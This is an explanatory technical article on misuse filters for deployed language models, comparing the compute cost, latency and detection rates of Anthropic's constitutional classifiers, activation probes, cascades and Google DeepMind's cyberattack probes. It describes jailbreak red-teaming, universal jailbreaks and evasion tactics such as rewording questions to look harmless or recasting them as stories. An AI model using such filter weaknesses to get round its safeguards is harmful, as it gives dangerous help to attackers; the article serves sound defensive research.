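# The trade-off between compute cost and detection in misuse filters for deployed language models

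## Misuse filters on deployed models and why their cost matters

A misuse filter is a classifier that a developer runs alongside a deployed language model, called the guarded model, to catch requests for dangerous help. Many of these requests are jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's own safety training. The filter scores the prompt, the reply or both, and if the score is high, the system blocks the exchange or sends it for a further check. Every filter uses extra computing power, misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones. Much of the recent research on these filters studies how far developers can reduce one of these problems before another gets worse.

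### How a filter works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token goes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for it, called the token's activations. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model can process a whole prompt in one forward pass, but it needs a new pass for each token of its reply.

The usual filter is a standalone classifier, a second and typically smaller language model that the developer has fine-tuned (trained further on examples) to produce a score instead of a reply. The score estimates how likely the text is to be harmful, and the filter flags any text that scores above a threshold set by the developer. Because the classifier runs its own forward passes over the same text, it adds compute to every exchange, harmful or not. Other filters, called probes, use less compute because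 they reuse activations that the guarded model has already computed.

A filter on the prompt can stop a request before the guarded model has written anything, but it has less information to use, because a request can look innocent until the model answers it. A filter on the reply scores the dangerous text itself. Chat services show text to users as the model generates it, so a reply filter has to score the unfinished answer repeatedly and cut it off midway if necessary, when the user may already have read part of it. A developer can run both filters, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did at first. Anthropic has since moved to filters that score the reply together with the prompt.

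A system can respond to a flagged request without refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that passes flagged requests from Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, to Claude Opus 5, which has weaker biological skills and can give a malicious user less help. Developers can also score conversations after they happen. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these offline monitors perform better than live filters because they don't face the same limits on compute and delay, but they cannot stop an answer that has already been sent.

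### Why developers add filters to refusal training

Refusal training, the older defence, teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. It works poorly against people who try hard to get around it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the public announcement of the company's first filter system, reports a test in which 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against a Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training and no filter. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary harmful requests, because Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in the paper behind the announcement, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, kept only prompts that had already drawn harmful answers from a model without refusal training. They had also tried training against successful attacks, but the resulting resistance did not reliably transfer between settings, for instance from text to code. Another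 advantage of a separate classifier is that the developer can retrain it without changing the guarded model.

Anthropic's filters cover a narrow range of subjects. When Anthropic first put them on a flagship model, Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, they covered only biological weapons. According to the policy text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic singles out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because a model that helps people with basic technical training to make them could greatly increase the number of possible attackers, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve in step. The size of this danger is uncertain. Epoch AI reviewed the tests that AI companies run for biological risk and concluded that they show little more than that the risk is plausible, though it thought this was enough to largely justify Anthropic's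 precautions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI also has a biology filter, with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology. By 2026 Anthropic's filters also covered cyberattacks. For Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block requests such as ransomware and exploit development while allowing debugging and patching.

The biosecurity specialists whom Anthropic consulted expected a model to contribute to these harms mainly by repeatedly helping with long, failure-prone processes. Leaking one fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin, adds little risk. The most concerning attack is therefore a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain.

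Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of $N$ steps that must all succeed. They assume that someone with an unguarded model has a 95% chance of success at each step. With the filter, an attacker as good as the best one in their tests gets a full answer 60% of the time. Otherwise the attacker gets half the detail, which lowers the chance of success at that step to 50%. The average chance per step is then $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$. Over 50 steps, the filter lowers the attacker's chance of completing the process by a factor of $(0.95/0.77)^{50}$, or about 36,000 (their own median estimate is $10^5$). The example shows why a filter that lets some full answers through can still be worth the compute it uses. They offer it only as an illustration, because real steps depend on one another and a real attacker can ask again after a failure.

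### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers and their price

Misuse filters are costly because dangerous exchanges are rare. To find a few, the filter has to score every exchange, and the developer pays for each one. In a January 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues quantified this cost for a commercial model.

Their filters are named after a constitution, which here means a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the list restricts acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals, but permits topics such as common medications and high-school chemistry. A helpful-only model, which had not been trained to refuse, used the list to generate queries in every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers created more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones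 and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless queries from contractors.

Adding examples written from the harmless half of the list improved the detection of harm by over 40%, probably because Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds by the number of harmless queries flagged. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to keep that number down, so it misses more attacks.

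They trained one classifier for prompts and one for replies. The reply classifier estimates, after each token, the probability that the complete reply will turn out harmful. For a reply of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ with label $y$ (1 if harmful), training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

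The sum penalises wrong estimates at every point in the reply. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, rewards the classifier for still predicting the next token, which keeps training stable and preserves the model's knowledge of language. Since a stop is final, the filter's decision in use depends on the highest score so far. Over the course of training, the researchers gradually replaced the score at each token with that running maximum. A classifier that gives its verdict as a word was more accurate on both prompts and replies, but the researchers used it only for prompts because token-by-token scoring made it simpler to show replies as the model writes them. In a check of 10,000 replies produced under attack, the reply filter stopped 117 only after harmful content had appeared.

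The paper's best-known result is that the filter withstood more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, or attacks by people invited to break it. Sharma and colleagues recruited 405 participants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 of them took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist built from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When full detail was required, the best participant succeeded on six, even with all their attempts pooled. Many of the high-scoring attacks exploited the grading, with very long answers or questions reworded to look harmless.

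But those hours were spent testing a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else. Both of its classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as large as the model they guarded, and the system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The size of the classifiers and the refusal rate made the system impractical for a general product.

The headline cost figures come from a later system, for which the researchers built both classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, restricted them to chemical weapons and extended the list of harmless content. On the 10,000 synthetic prompts, the filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the compute cost of running the guarded model, an estimate that Sharma and colleagues derived from Anthropic's price list. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about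 19 more refusals in their sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant.

So the 3,000 hours and the 23.7% describe different filters, and the paper includes no human red-teaming of the one that uses less compute. A public demo in February 2025, limited to chemical weapons, gave a less reassuring result than the bounty. According to Anthropic, four participants got through all eight of the demo's questions on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

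Sharma and colleagues described their costs as compatible with deployment. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, wrote that these costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The 2025 figures are no longer the state of the art. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor adds roughly 1% overhead on Claude Opus 4 traffic, with a refusal rate of 0.05%. Anthropic made all these measurements on its own product.

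### Compute, missed harm and blocked harmless use

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users. To catch more attacks and block fewer legitimate users, the developer needs a better classifier. That can come from better training data or from a larger model, which takes more compute to run.

A developer who sets targets for only two of the three quantities (compute, missed misuse and wrongly blocked legitimate requests) can meet both with a useless filter. Without a limit on wrongly blocked requests, the filter can block everything, which uses no compute and misses no misuse. Without a limit on missed misuse, it can let everything through, which also uses no compute and never blocks a legitimate user. Without a limit on compute, the developer could have the largest available model reason at length about every message, and the filter might then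 cost more to run than the service it protects.

Anthropic deliberately came close to the first of these extremes. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, the filter blocked almost all biology queries, because the company judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a finer classifier would delay the model by weeks or months. It had also widened what it calls the safety margin of its cyber filter, a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. Even so, within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

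In August the biology filter moved the other way. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to spell out benign uses and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Accuracy seems to have improved, since the new training data better separates benign requests from harmful ones. But Anthropic gave no miss rate in its announcement and said only that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the reduction came from greater accuracy and how much from greater leniency.

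Averages over all traffic can also hide which users the false positives affect most. The 2025 chemical-weapons filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level set. Working chemists could therefore get much worse service even though the rise across all users was only 0.38 points. At the same detection rate, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so some of the chemists' false positives resulted from a decision to save compute.

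Sharma and colleagues handled the conflict between compute, false positives and detection by fixing the first two. They fixed compute by using Haiku as the base for both classifiers. They capped false positives at 0.5 points above the unguarded model on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, at 5% on WildChat's single-turn queries, and at 5 points above the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. They then searched for the combination of the two thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks. Under these limits, 4.4% of attacks still succeeded, and a larger classifier or a looser cap on false positives would probably have lowered that figure.

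## How the compute cost of a filter is measured

Researchers usually estimate how much compute a filter uses by counting floating-point operations, which are single multiplications and additions. A language model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A linear probe also needs about two operations per weight, because it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A probe that reads $L$ layers with $d$ activations each, where $d$ is the model's width, has $Ld$ weights and therefore needs about $2Ld$ operations per token.

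In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues work through an example with Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. They estimate that a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. One pass through the 4-billion-parameter version, which stands in for a small standalone classifier, needs about 8 billion. Their probe figure assumes 46 layers and a width of 4,096, but the model's published configuration has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. With those values,

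$$2Ld = 2 \times 62 \times 5{,}376 = 666{,}624,$$

which is 77% higher. The correction hardly affects their argument, since the classifier still costs about 12,000 times as much as the probe (down from 21,000). Newer models give similar numbers. Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, lists 60 layers of the same width and 30.7 billion parameters for Gemma 4 31B. A probe on all of those layers would need about 645,000 operations per token, or 0.001% of the 61 billion that the model itself needs.

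For a standalone classifier that reads the same text once, the added compute, as a share of the guarded model's, is the ratio of their parameter counts. A 4-billion-parameter classifier adds about 15% to the compute of a 27-billion-parameter model, and a classifier as large as the guarded model doubles the compute.

A filter's total compute depends on how often it runs as well as on the compute per run, because some filters run at every token and others only once. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) probe LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with a small six-layer neural network. They give the probe's size as 12.6 million parameters, but the layer sizes they list add up to about 13.9 million. At the larger size, one run takes about 28 million operations, 42 times as many as the linear probe on Gemma 3 needs for a token. But their probe runs only once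 per prompt, on the activations of the last token, so a linear probe that scores every token has used more operations in total by the 42nd token.

The $2N$ estimate also leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. That work grows with the length of the text, so the estimate is less accurate for long documents. Some probes also use a form of attention, but they can avoid this growth. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, points out that the score of such a probe is a weighted average over tokens. The filter can store the two running sums that make up the average and add one term to each when a new token arrives, so it never has to go back over the earlier text.

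### The baselines behind published costs

AI companies rarely publish operation counts for their own filters, because the counts would reveal the size of their models. They publish ratios instead, and each ratio depends on what the filter is compared with.

The most useful baseline for a developer is the compute needed to run the guarded model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this baseline for prompt filters in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). Their guarded model was the largest model in their experiments, and their four standalone classifiers used about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute. They list 0.1% for a probe that keeps a moving average of its scores and 4.25% for a filter made by retraining a copy of the guarded model's last layer.

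The figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because the real ones depend on an architecture that Anthropic keeps confidential. The probe's 0.1% is probably too high, since even a probe on every layer of a Gemma model adds about a hundredth of that. The retrained layer's 4.25% is harder to judge. That filter also adds a short question to the prompt, asking whether it is harmful, and the guarded model must process the extra tokens. In the table, the question accounts for 3%, which leaves 1.25% for the layer itself. That would be right for a model with 80 layers that each use the same compute, but with 40 such layers the total would be 5.5%. The true figures could shift the 5% overhead limit below which the 2025 study recommends the moving-average probe as the first stage of a cascade.

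*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a different baseline, Anthropic's implementation of its previous filter. The third column of the table gives the published shares. The last column converts them to another baseline from the same paper, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and run on all traffic.

| System | Guarded model | Cost relative to the previous filter | Cost relative to a Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic (calculated) |
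|---|---|---|---|
| Previous filter (separate prompt and reply classifiers) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 156% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 234% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 43% |
| Production system (probe, then classifier) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 5.5% |

The conversion is possible because Cunningham and colleagues describe the cascade's two stages. A cascade's compute cost is the cost of running the first stage on all traffic plus the cost of running the second on the share that is escalated. The first stage was about a third of the size of the second, the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times as much compute as running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on everything, so 27.8% on one scale corresponds to 43% on the other. The production system's converted figure can be checked against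 its design, and the two agree, since its probe uses almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The match is less exact with another of their figures, a threefold cut in compute cost from the new second-stage classifier alone, which would put the production system at 7%.

Such conversions help in comparing the paper's headline savings, which use different baselines. The production system's 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier. The paper also reports a 100-fold reduction relative to the Haiku 4.5 classifier, measured on a fixed set of test exchanges. To save that much, the probe can escalate only about 1% of the text. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the production system on live traffic without acting on its decisions, and the saving relative to the Haiku 4.5 classifier was about 18-fold.

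None of these figures can be converted into a share of the guarded model's compute, because Anthropic hasn't published that share for the previous filter. The 23.7% overhead that Anthropic reported in January 2025 is for an older filter than the one in the table. The filter in the table had a smaller reply classifier and guarded a later model. Multiplying the production system's 3.5% by 23.7% gives 0.8%, which is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for its new system on Opus 4 traffic, but the agreement may be a coincidence.

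Price is another measure. Kramár and colleagues measure the cost of a language-model filter by the price of calling the model through Google's API. By this measure, their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a filter that prompts Gemini 2.5 Flash. A price includes the seller's margin and depends on how efficiently its hardware runs, so an outsider can't convert it into a number of operations. The ratio of two prices is more informative if the company takes similar margins on both models. Anthropic's 23.7% depends on the same assumption.

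Kramár and colleagues leave thinking tokens, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, out of their measure of compute cost. This understates the cost of filters that reason, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often wrote far more than the minimum of 128 thinking tokens. Counting these tokens would not change the ranking of Flash above Pro, since Flash beat Pro at every cost level even when they were left out. The gap between probes and language models is probably wider than reported.

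Even within one paper, a share of queries may not equal a share of cost. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade that sends 8% of queries to Flash costs about 2% as much as sending all of them, though the figure would be 8% if every query cost the same. One possible reason is that the cascade sent mostly short prompts to Flash, while the test data include prompts of more than 900,000 tokens. They give the share of queries as about 3% in an appendix, but at equal cost per query that would still be more than the cost they report.

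### What operation counts leave out

Without prompt caching, an exchange classifier that checks a reply as it is generated has to reread the prompt and the earlier part of the reply at every check. Caching avoids this by storing the intermediate results for text the classifier has already read. Suppose that a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the reply has 500, and that the classifier checks the prompt once and then the exchange after every 50 tokens of the reply. It processes 13,750 tokens without caching and 1,500 with it. The compute per token is $2N$ in both cases, but the total compute differs by a factor of about nine. Cunningham and colleagues credit caching with making their exchange classifier practical to run. The server has to keep the stored results in memory until the reply is finished.

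A filter's cost also depends on the mix of prompt and reply tokens. Prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens that Anthropic's models process, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues concentrated on prompt filters in 2025. When a filter adds a question to the end of a prompt, the relative increase in tokens depends on the prompt's length. A 30-token question adds 3% to a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 30% to a prompt of 100.

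On real hardware, a reply token takes more time to process than a prompt token, although both count as the same number of operations under the $2N$ rule. A processor can handle all the tokens of a prompt together. To write a reply, it has to load the model's parameters from memory again for each new token, so it may spend more time moving data than calculating. Servers reduce this overhead by generating replies for many users at once. A classifier that reads a reply in batches of tokens also shares each load among them, so its share of the hardware's time can be smaller than its share of the operations. A classifier that runs after every token loses this advantage. The papers on Anthropic's and Google's filters include no measurements of this memory traffic in live use, so their compute figures don't show how large it is.

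Training a probe on saved activations can also take a lot of memory. An all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B reads 333,312 activations per token, or about 0.67 megabytes at two bytes each, so saving them for a single prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 0.67 gigabytes. In normal use the filter doesn't have to store them, because it can add each layer's contribution to the score as soon as the guarded model has computed that layer.

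Anthropic and Google DeepMind give opposite advice about saving activations for training because their probes read different numbers of layers. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues use a probe that reads all layers. They recompute the activations during training because moving saved ones between kinds of storage took far longer. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues read a single layer and recommend saving the activations to disk, which makes trying out new probes much faster. With very long prompts, however, the activations no longer fitted into their chips' fast memory, and training took 22 times as much compute as with short prompts. They had to write their own data-loading software, which made the chips process data about five times as fast. Each probe is trained only once, so at high traffic training adds little to the compute used per exchange, but it limits how many designs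 a team can try.

Engineering work can also affect published comparisons. When Anthropic replaced its exchange classifier with the two-stage cascade, compute cost fell by a factor of 5.4, but the company had also moved to newer models and improved the software that runs them, so the drop can't all be credited to the cascade. During development, Cunningham and colleagues also found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks, so a filter that uses little compute may still require expensive testing of the infrastructure around it.

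### Delay before and during a reply

A filter's compute use and the delay it adds (latency) are separate quantities. A large classifier on its own hardware may use a lot of compute without making the user wait, while a small one can delay every reply if the system runs it at a point where the reply has to wait for the result.

Khatri and colleagues write the total response time of a system with one filter before the guarded model and another after it as

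$$L_{\text{guard}} = T_{\text{pf}} + T_{\text{llm}} + T_{\text{rf}} + 2T_{\text{net}}.$$

The terms are the times taken by the prompt filter, the guarded model and the reply filter, plus a network delay for each filter that runs as an external service. They cite measurements of between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different standalone classifiers. Two filters would thus add anything from 8 milliseconds to almost three seconds, before network delays. For a probe, they replace the sum with a maximum,

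$$L_{\text{probe}} = \max(T_{\text{llm}}, T_{\text{probe}}),$$

because the probe runs on the same machine while the guarded model works. Their probes took less than a millisecond, against 50 to 500 milliseconds for a typical reply.

The comparison overstates the delay from standalone classifiers. The sum applies only if each step waits for the one before, and a prompt filter doesn't have to run first. Cunningham and colleagues noted in 2025 that a small classifier can read the prompt at the same time as the guarded model and finish before the first token of the reply appears. The system then wastes some of the guarded model's compute on prompts it later blocks, but these are rare. The maximum slightly understates the delay from the probe in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, which needs the activations of the prompt's last token and so can't start until the guarded model has read the whole prompt,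 but the probe adds less than a millisecond.

A filter that reuses the guarded model's computation can still delay the reply, for example by adding a question to the prompt, which gives the model extra tokens to process. In a cascade, the second stage delays only the exchanges that the first stage escalates. A chat service might accept a long delay on a few percent of exchanges but not on all of them, so average delay is a poor measure of what users notice.

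For filters that run during the reply, the delay depends on how often they check and whether the guarded model waits for the verdict. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to check a reply after each sentence. The system holds each sentence in a buffer until the filter passes it. Meanwhile, the guarded model writes the next sentence, so the text on the user's screen stays about a sentence behind.

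To estimate the delay, they replayed replies from their test data in a simulation. The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 pieces of about 10 tokens each, and a check took 36 milliseconds. If the guarded model stopped for every check, the user would wait an extra $16 \times 36 = 576$ milliseconds in total. With the buffer, a check causes no delay as long as it takes less time than writing the next piece:

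$$T_{\text{check}} \le \frac{c}{v},$$

where $c$ is the number of tokens in a piece and $v$ is the number of tokens that the guarded model writes per second. For these values, the limit is about 278 tokens per second. In the simulation, the buffer added only the last check's 36 milliseconds at speeds of 20 to 160 tokens per second. At 320, each piece took 31 milliseconds to write, the checks fell slightly behind, and the total delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

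These figures don't include the wait for the first sentence. At 20 tokens per second, the guarded model needs half a second to write 10 tokens, and the user sees nothing until the filter has checked them. The simulation also uses the same average duration for every check, but on a busy server requests queue and some checks take much longer.

A filter that runs once, after the guarded model has finished, also adds 36 milliseconds in the simulation. But at 20 tokens per second, an average reply takes eight seconds to write. The service must either make the user wait the full eight seconds or show text that no filter has checked.

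The buffer hides the delay of the 16 checks, but they still take compute. Without caching, the filter would read 1,360 tokens over a 160-token reply, not counting the prompt. Yu and colleagues don't report this compute, but they do measure how much the guarded model saves when the filter stops an unsafe reply early. Across five test sets, the filter reached its verdict after 5% to 27% of the reply, which saved the guarded model an average of 64 to 451 tokens. On ordinary traffic, where very few replies are unsafe, those savings would offset only a small part of the compute used by the checks.

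## How detection is measured at a tolerable rate of false alarms

Lowering a filter's threshold raises both its detection rate and its false positive rate, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Researchers combine the two into one number in several ways, and the choice can change which filter looks best.

### The ROC curve and rare harm

Let $S_1$ be the score of a random harmful exchange and $S_0$ the score of a random harmless one. At a threshold $\tau$, the detection rate (or true positive rate, TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are

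$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = P(S_1 > \tau), \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = P(S_0 > \tau).$$

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Many papers report only the area under this curve, the AUROC. If no scores tie, the area equals $P(S_1 > S_0)$, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

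The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, but a developer can use only a small part of that range. If a hypothetical service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely change that share, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to almost 9%.

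In general, if a share $\pi$ of the traffic is harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, applies this formula to a monitor that catches 95.4% of bad behaviour and has a false positive rate of 5.6%. On the benchmark, where 8.1% of cases are bad, about 60% of the monitor's alerts are correct. If one case in 100,000 were bad, as in the invented service, only about one alert in 5,900 would be correct.

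A filter can have a high AUROC and still detect few attacks at low false positive rates. Suppose that filter A catches no attacks until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and catches all of them from that rate upward. Its AUROC is 0.99. Filter B catches 90% of attacks with no false positives, but scores the other 10% no differently from harmless traffic. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.95, yet at a false positive rate of 0.1% it catches 90% of attacks while filter A catches none.

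Published results show a milder version of the problem. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model for cybersecurity, reports an AUROC of 0.966 for a fast classifier on WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreak prompts. At one threshold, the classifier caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because the harmless requests in this test imitate jailbreaks. But the test has only 210 harmless requests, so each false alarm adds almost half a percentage point to the measured rate, and the test is far too small to check a limit of 0.1%.

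Measuring a low false positive rate requires a large sample of harmless traffic. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 harmless requests would contain about 100 false positives, give or take 10. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 Claude.ai conversations to compare refusal rates. At the same 0.1% rate, a sample of that size would contain about five false positives, give or take two.

### Area on a logarithmic axis

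In their 2025 study of prompt filters, Cunningham and colleagues kept the idea of an area but plotted the false positive rate on a logarithmic axis and counted only the part from 0.001 to 0.1. Divided by the width of that range, the area is

$$A_{\log} = \frac{1}{\ln 100}\int_{0.001}^{0.1} \frac{\text{TPR}(f)}{f}\,df,$$

where $\text{TPR}(f)$ is the detection rate at a false positive rate of $f$. This is an average detection rate in which the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. In an ordinary AUROC, the range from 0.1% to 1% makes up 0.9% of the axis. On the logarithmic measure, filter A scores 0.50 and filter B 0.90, which reverses their order.

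Cunningham and colleagues averaged the detection rate over a range of false positive rates because they found it too noisy at any single one. But half of the average's weight falls on false positive rates between 1% and 10%, which a chat service could hardly accept on ordinary traffic. A filter that does well there can therefore outrank one that is better at 0.1%. The wide range had some justification, since their harmless test cases included OR-Bench, which has many prompts that only look harmful. They expected far more false positives on this set than on typical conversations. A threshold that flags 5% of such prompts might be usable in practice, but the average doesn't show whether it is.

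### Attack success at a fixed refusal rate

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compared filters at a single threshold instead. They set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, and then counted the attacks that still succeeded. With $n$ WildChat conversations and $M$ attacks, the threshold $\tau$ and the attack success rate (ASR) satisfy

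$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_j > \tau] = 0.001, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[h_i = 1 \text{ and } s_i \le \tau].$$

Here $s$ is the highest score the filter gives at any point in the exchange, and $h_i$ is 1 if a grader judges the whole reply harmful. An attack counts as stopped even if the flag comes after some of the harmful text has appeared, so the measure may understate the attacks' true success rate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

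Detection at a fixed rate of false alarms is easier to interpret than the area under a curve, because it compares all filters at the same rate of false alarms for ordinary users. But the threshold depends on only a few conversations, such as the ten with the highest scores in a sample of 10,000. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on false positives but abandoned them because the jumps in the results were confusing.

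Attacks can also fail without being blocked by the filter, so a low success rate doesn't always mean good detection. Sharma and colleagues ran a random sample of prompts from their bug bounty on a model with no safety training, and only about 16% succeeded, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filter. Refusal training lowered the rate to 14%, and adding filters on prompts and replies lowered it to 0.5%. On the synthetic jailbreaks, which the researchers had selected because they worked on an unguarded model, a different filter lowered the rate from 86% to 4.4%. The final rates differ by a factor of nine, but as shares of the success rate without a filter they are much closer, at 3.6% and 5.1%.

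The 0.1% rate on WildChat is also only a rough guide to refusals in live use. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds this way for three systems that they later ran on Anthropic's traffic. The previous filter refused 0.073% of live queries, the exchange classifier 0.038% and the two-stage cascade 0.036%. The first two had the same calibration, but the previous filter refused almost twice as much live traffic as the exchange classifier. In the cascade, the 0.1% applied to the second stage alone, so the first stage could only lower the total refusal rate.

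### Google DeepMind's weighted error

The measure that Kramár and colleagues use for their cyberattack filters has no fixed false positive rate. It is a weighted average of error rates on nine test sets, and for each probe they choose the threshold that minimises the same average on separate validation data. False positives on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, false positives on harmless security questions a weight of 2, and missed attacks a weight of 5. The published formula attaches a weight to each test set, but the reported errors come out only if the weights apply to the averages of the three groups:

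$$E = \frac{50\,\bar F_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\,\bar F_{\text{security}} + w\,\bar M}{52 + w}, \qquad w = 5.$$

$\bar F$ is the average false positive rate in a group, and $\bar M$ is the average miss rate. An appendix repeats the comparison with $w = 1$, the value Kramár and colleagues used in an earlier version of the study. The table compares two prompted language models with the probe Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments. The three group averages and the two errors marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published rates.

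| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe, tuned for $w=5$ | Selected probe, tuned for $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| False positives, security questions | 16.9% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| Missed attacks | 11.5% | 19.0% | 16.5% | 28.7% |
| Weighted error with $w=5$ | 2.04% | 2.21% | 2.64% | 2.8%* |
| Weighted error with $w=1$ | 1.32% | 0.94% | 1.6%* | 0.88% |

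With the main weights, Flash has the lowest error and the probe the highest. With a weight of $w = 1$ on misses, the order reverses. Flash and Pro answer only yes or no, so they have no threshold to adjust and make the same mistakes under both weightings. Pro misses more attacks than Flash but flags fewer harmless prompts, so its error is lower than Flash's when $w$ is below about 3.7. The finding that Flash beats Pro at every cost level therefore depends on the weights.

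The probe gains from the lower weight because its threshold can be retuned. At the threshold tuned for $w=5$, its error under the lower weight would be about 1.6%, still worse than Flash's. Retuning cut its false positives sharply, but it then missed 28.7% of attacks on average and 70% of those that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues called such miss rates extremely high and raised the weight to 5 because of them.

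The paper also states that one version of the probe outperforms all the language models, but its main table doesn't support this. That version has an error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash's and Pro's, and no probe in the table beats either model. Even with the lower weight, its error is 0.95%, against Pro's 0.94%. The selected probe does beat all the language models at the lower weight, but that result also depends on averaging within groups. If the weights applied to each test set separately, as the published formula is written, Flash and the selected probe would be almost level at about 1.6%.

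Differences of this size can come from a few prompts. One of the two sets of ordinary prompts contains only 812, all very long, and each false positive among them adds 0.054 points to the main weighted error. The selected probe flagged ten of these prompts and Flash flagged six. The probe's four additional false positives account for more than a third of the gap between 2.04% and 2.64%. Kramár and colleagues warn that the uncertainty is large.

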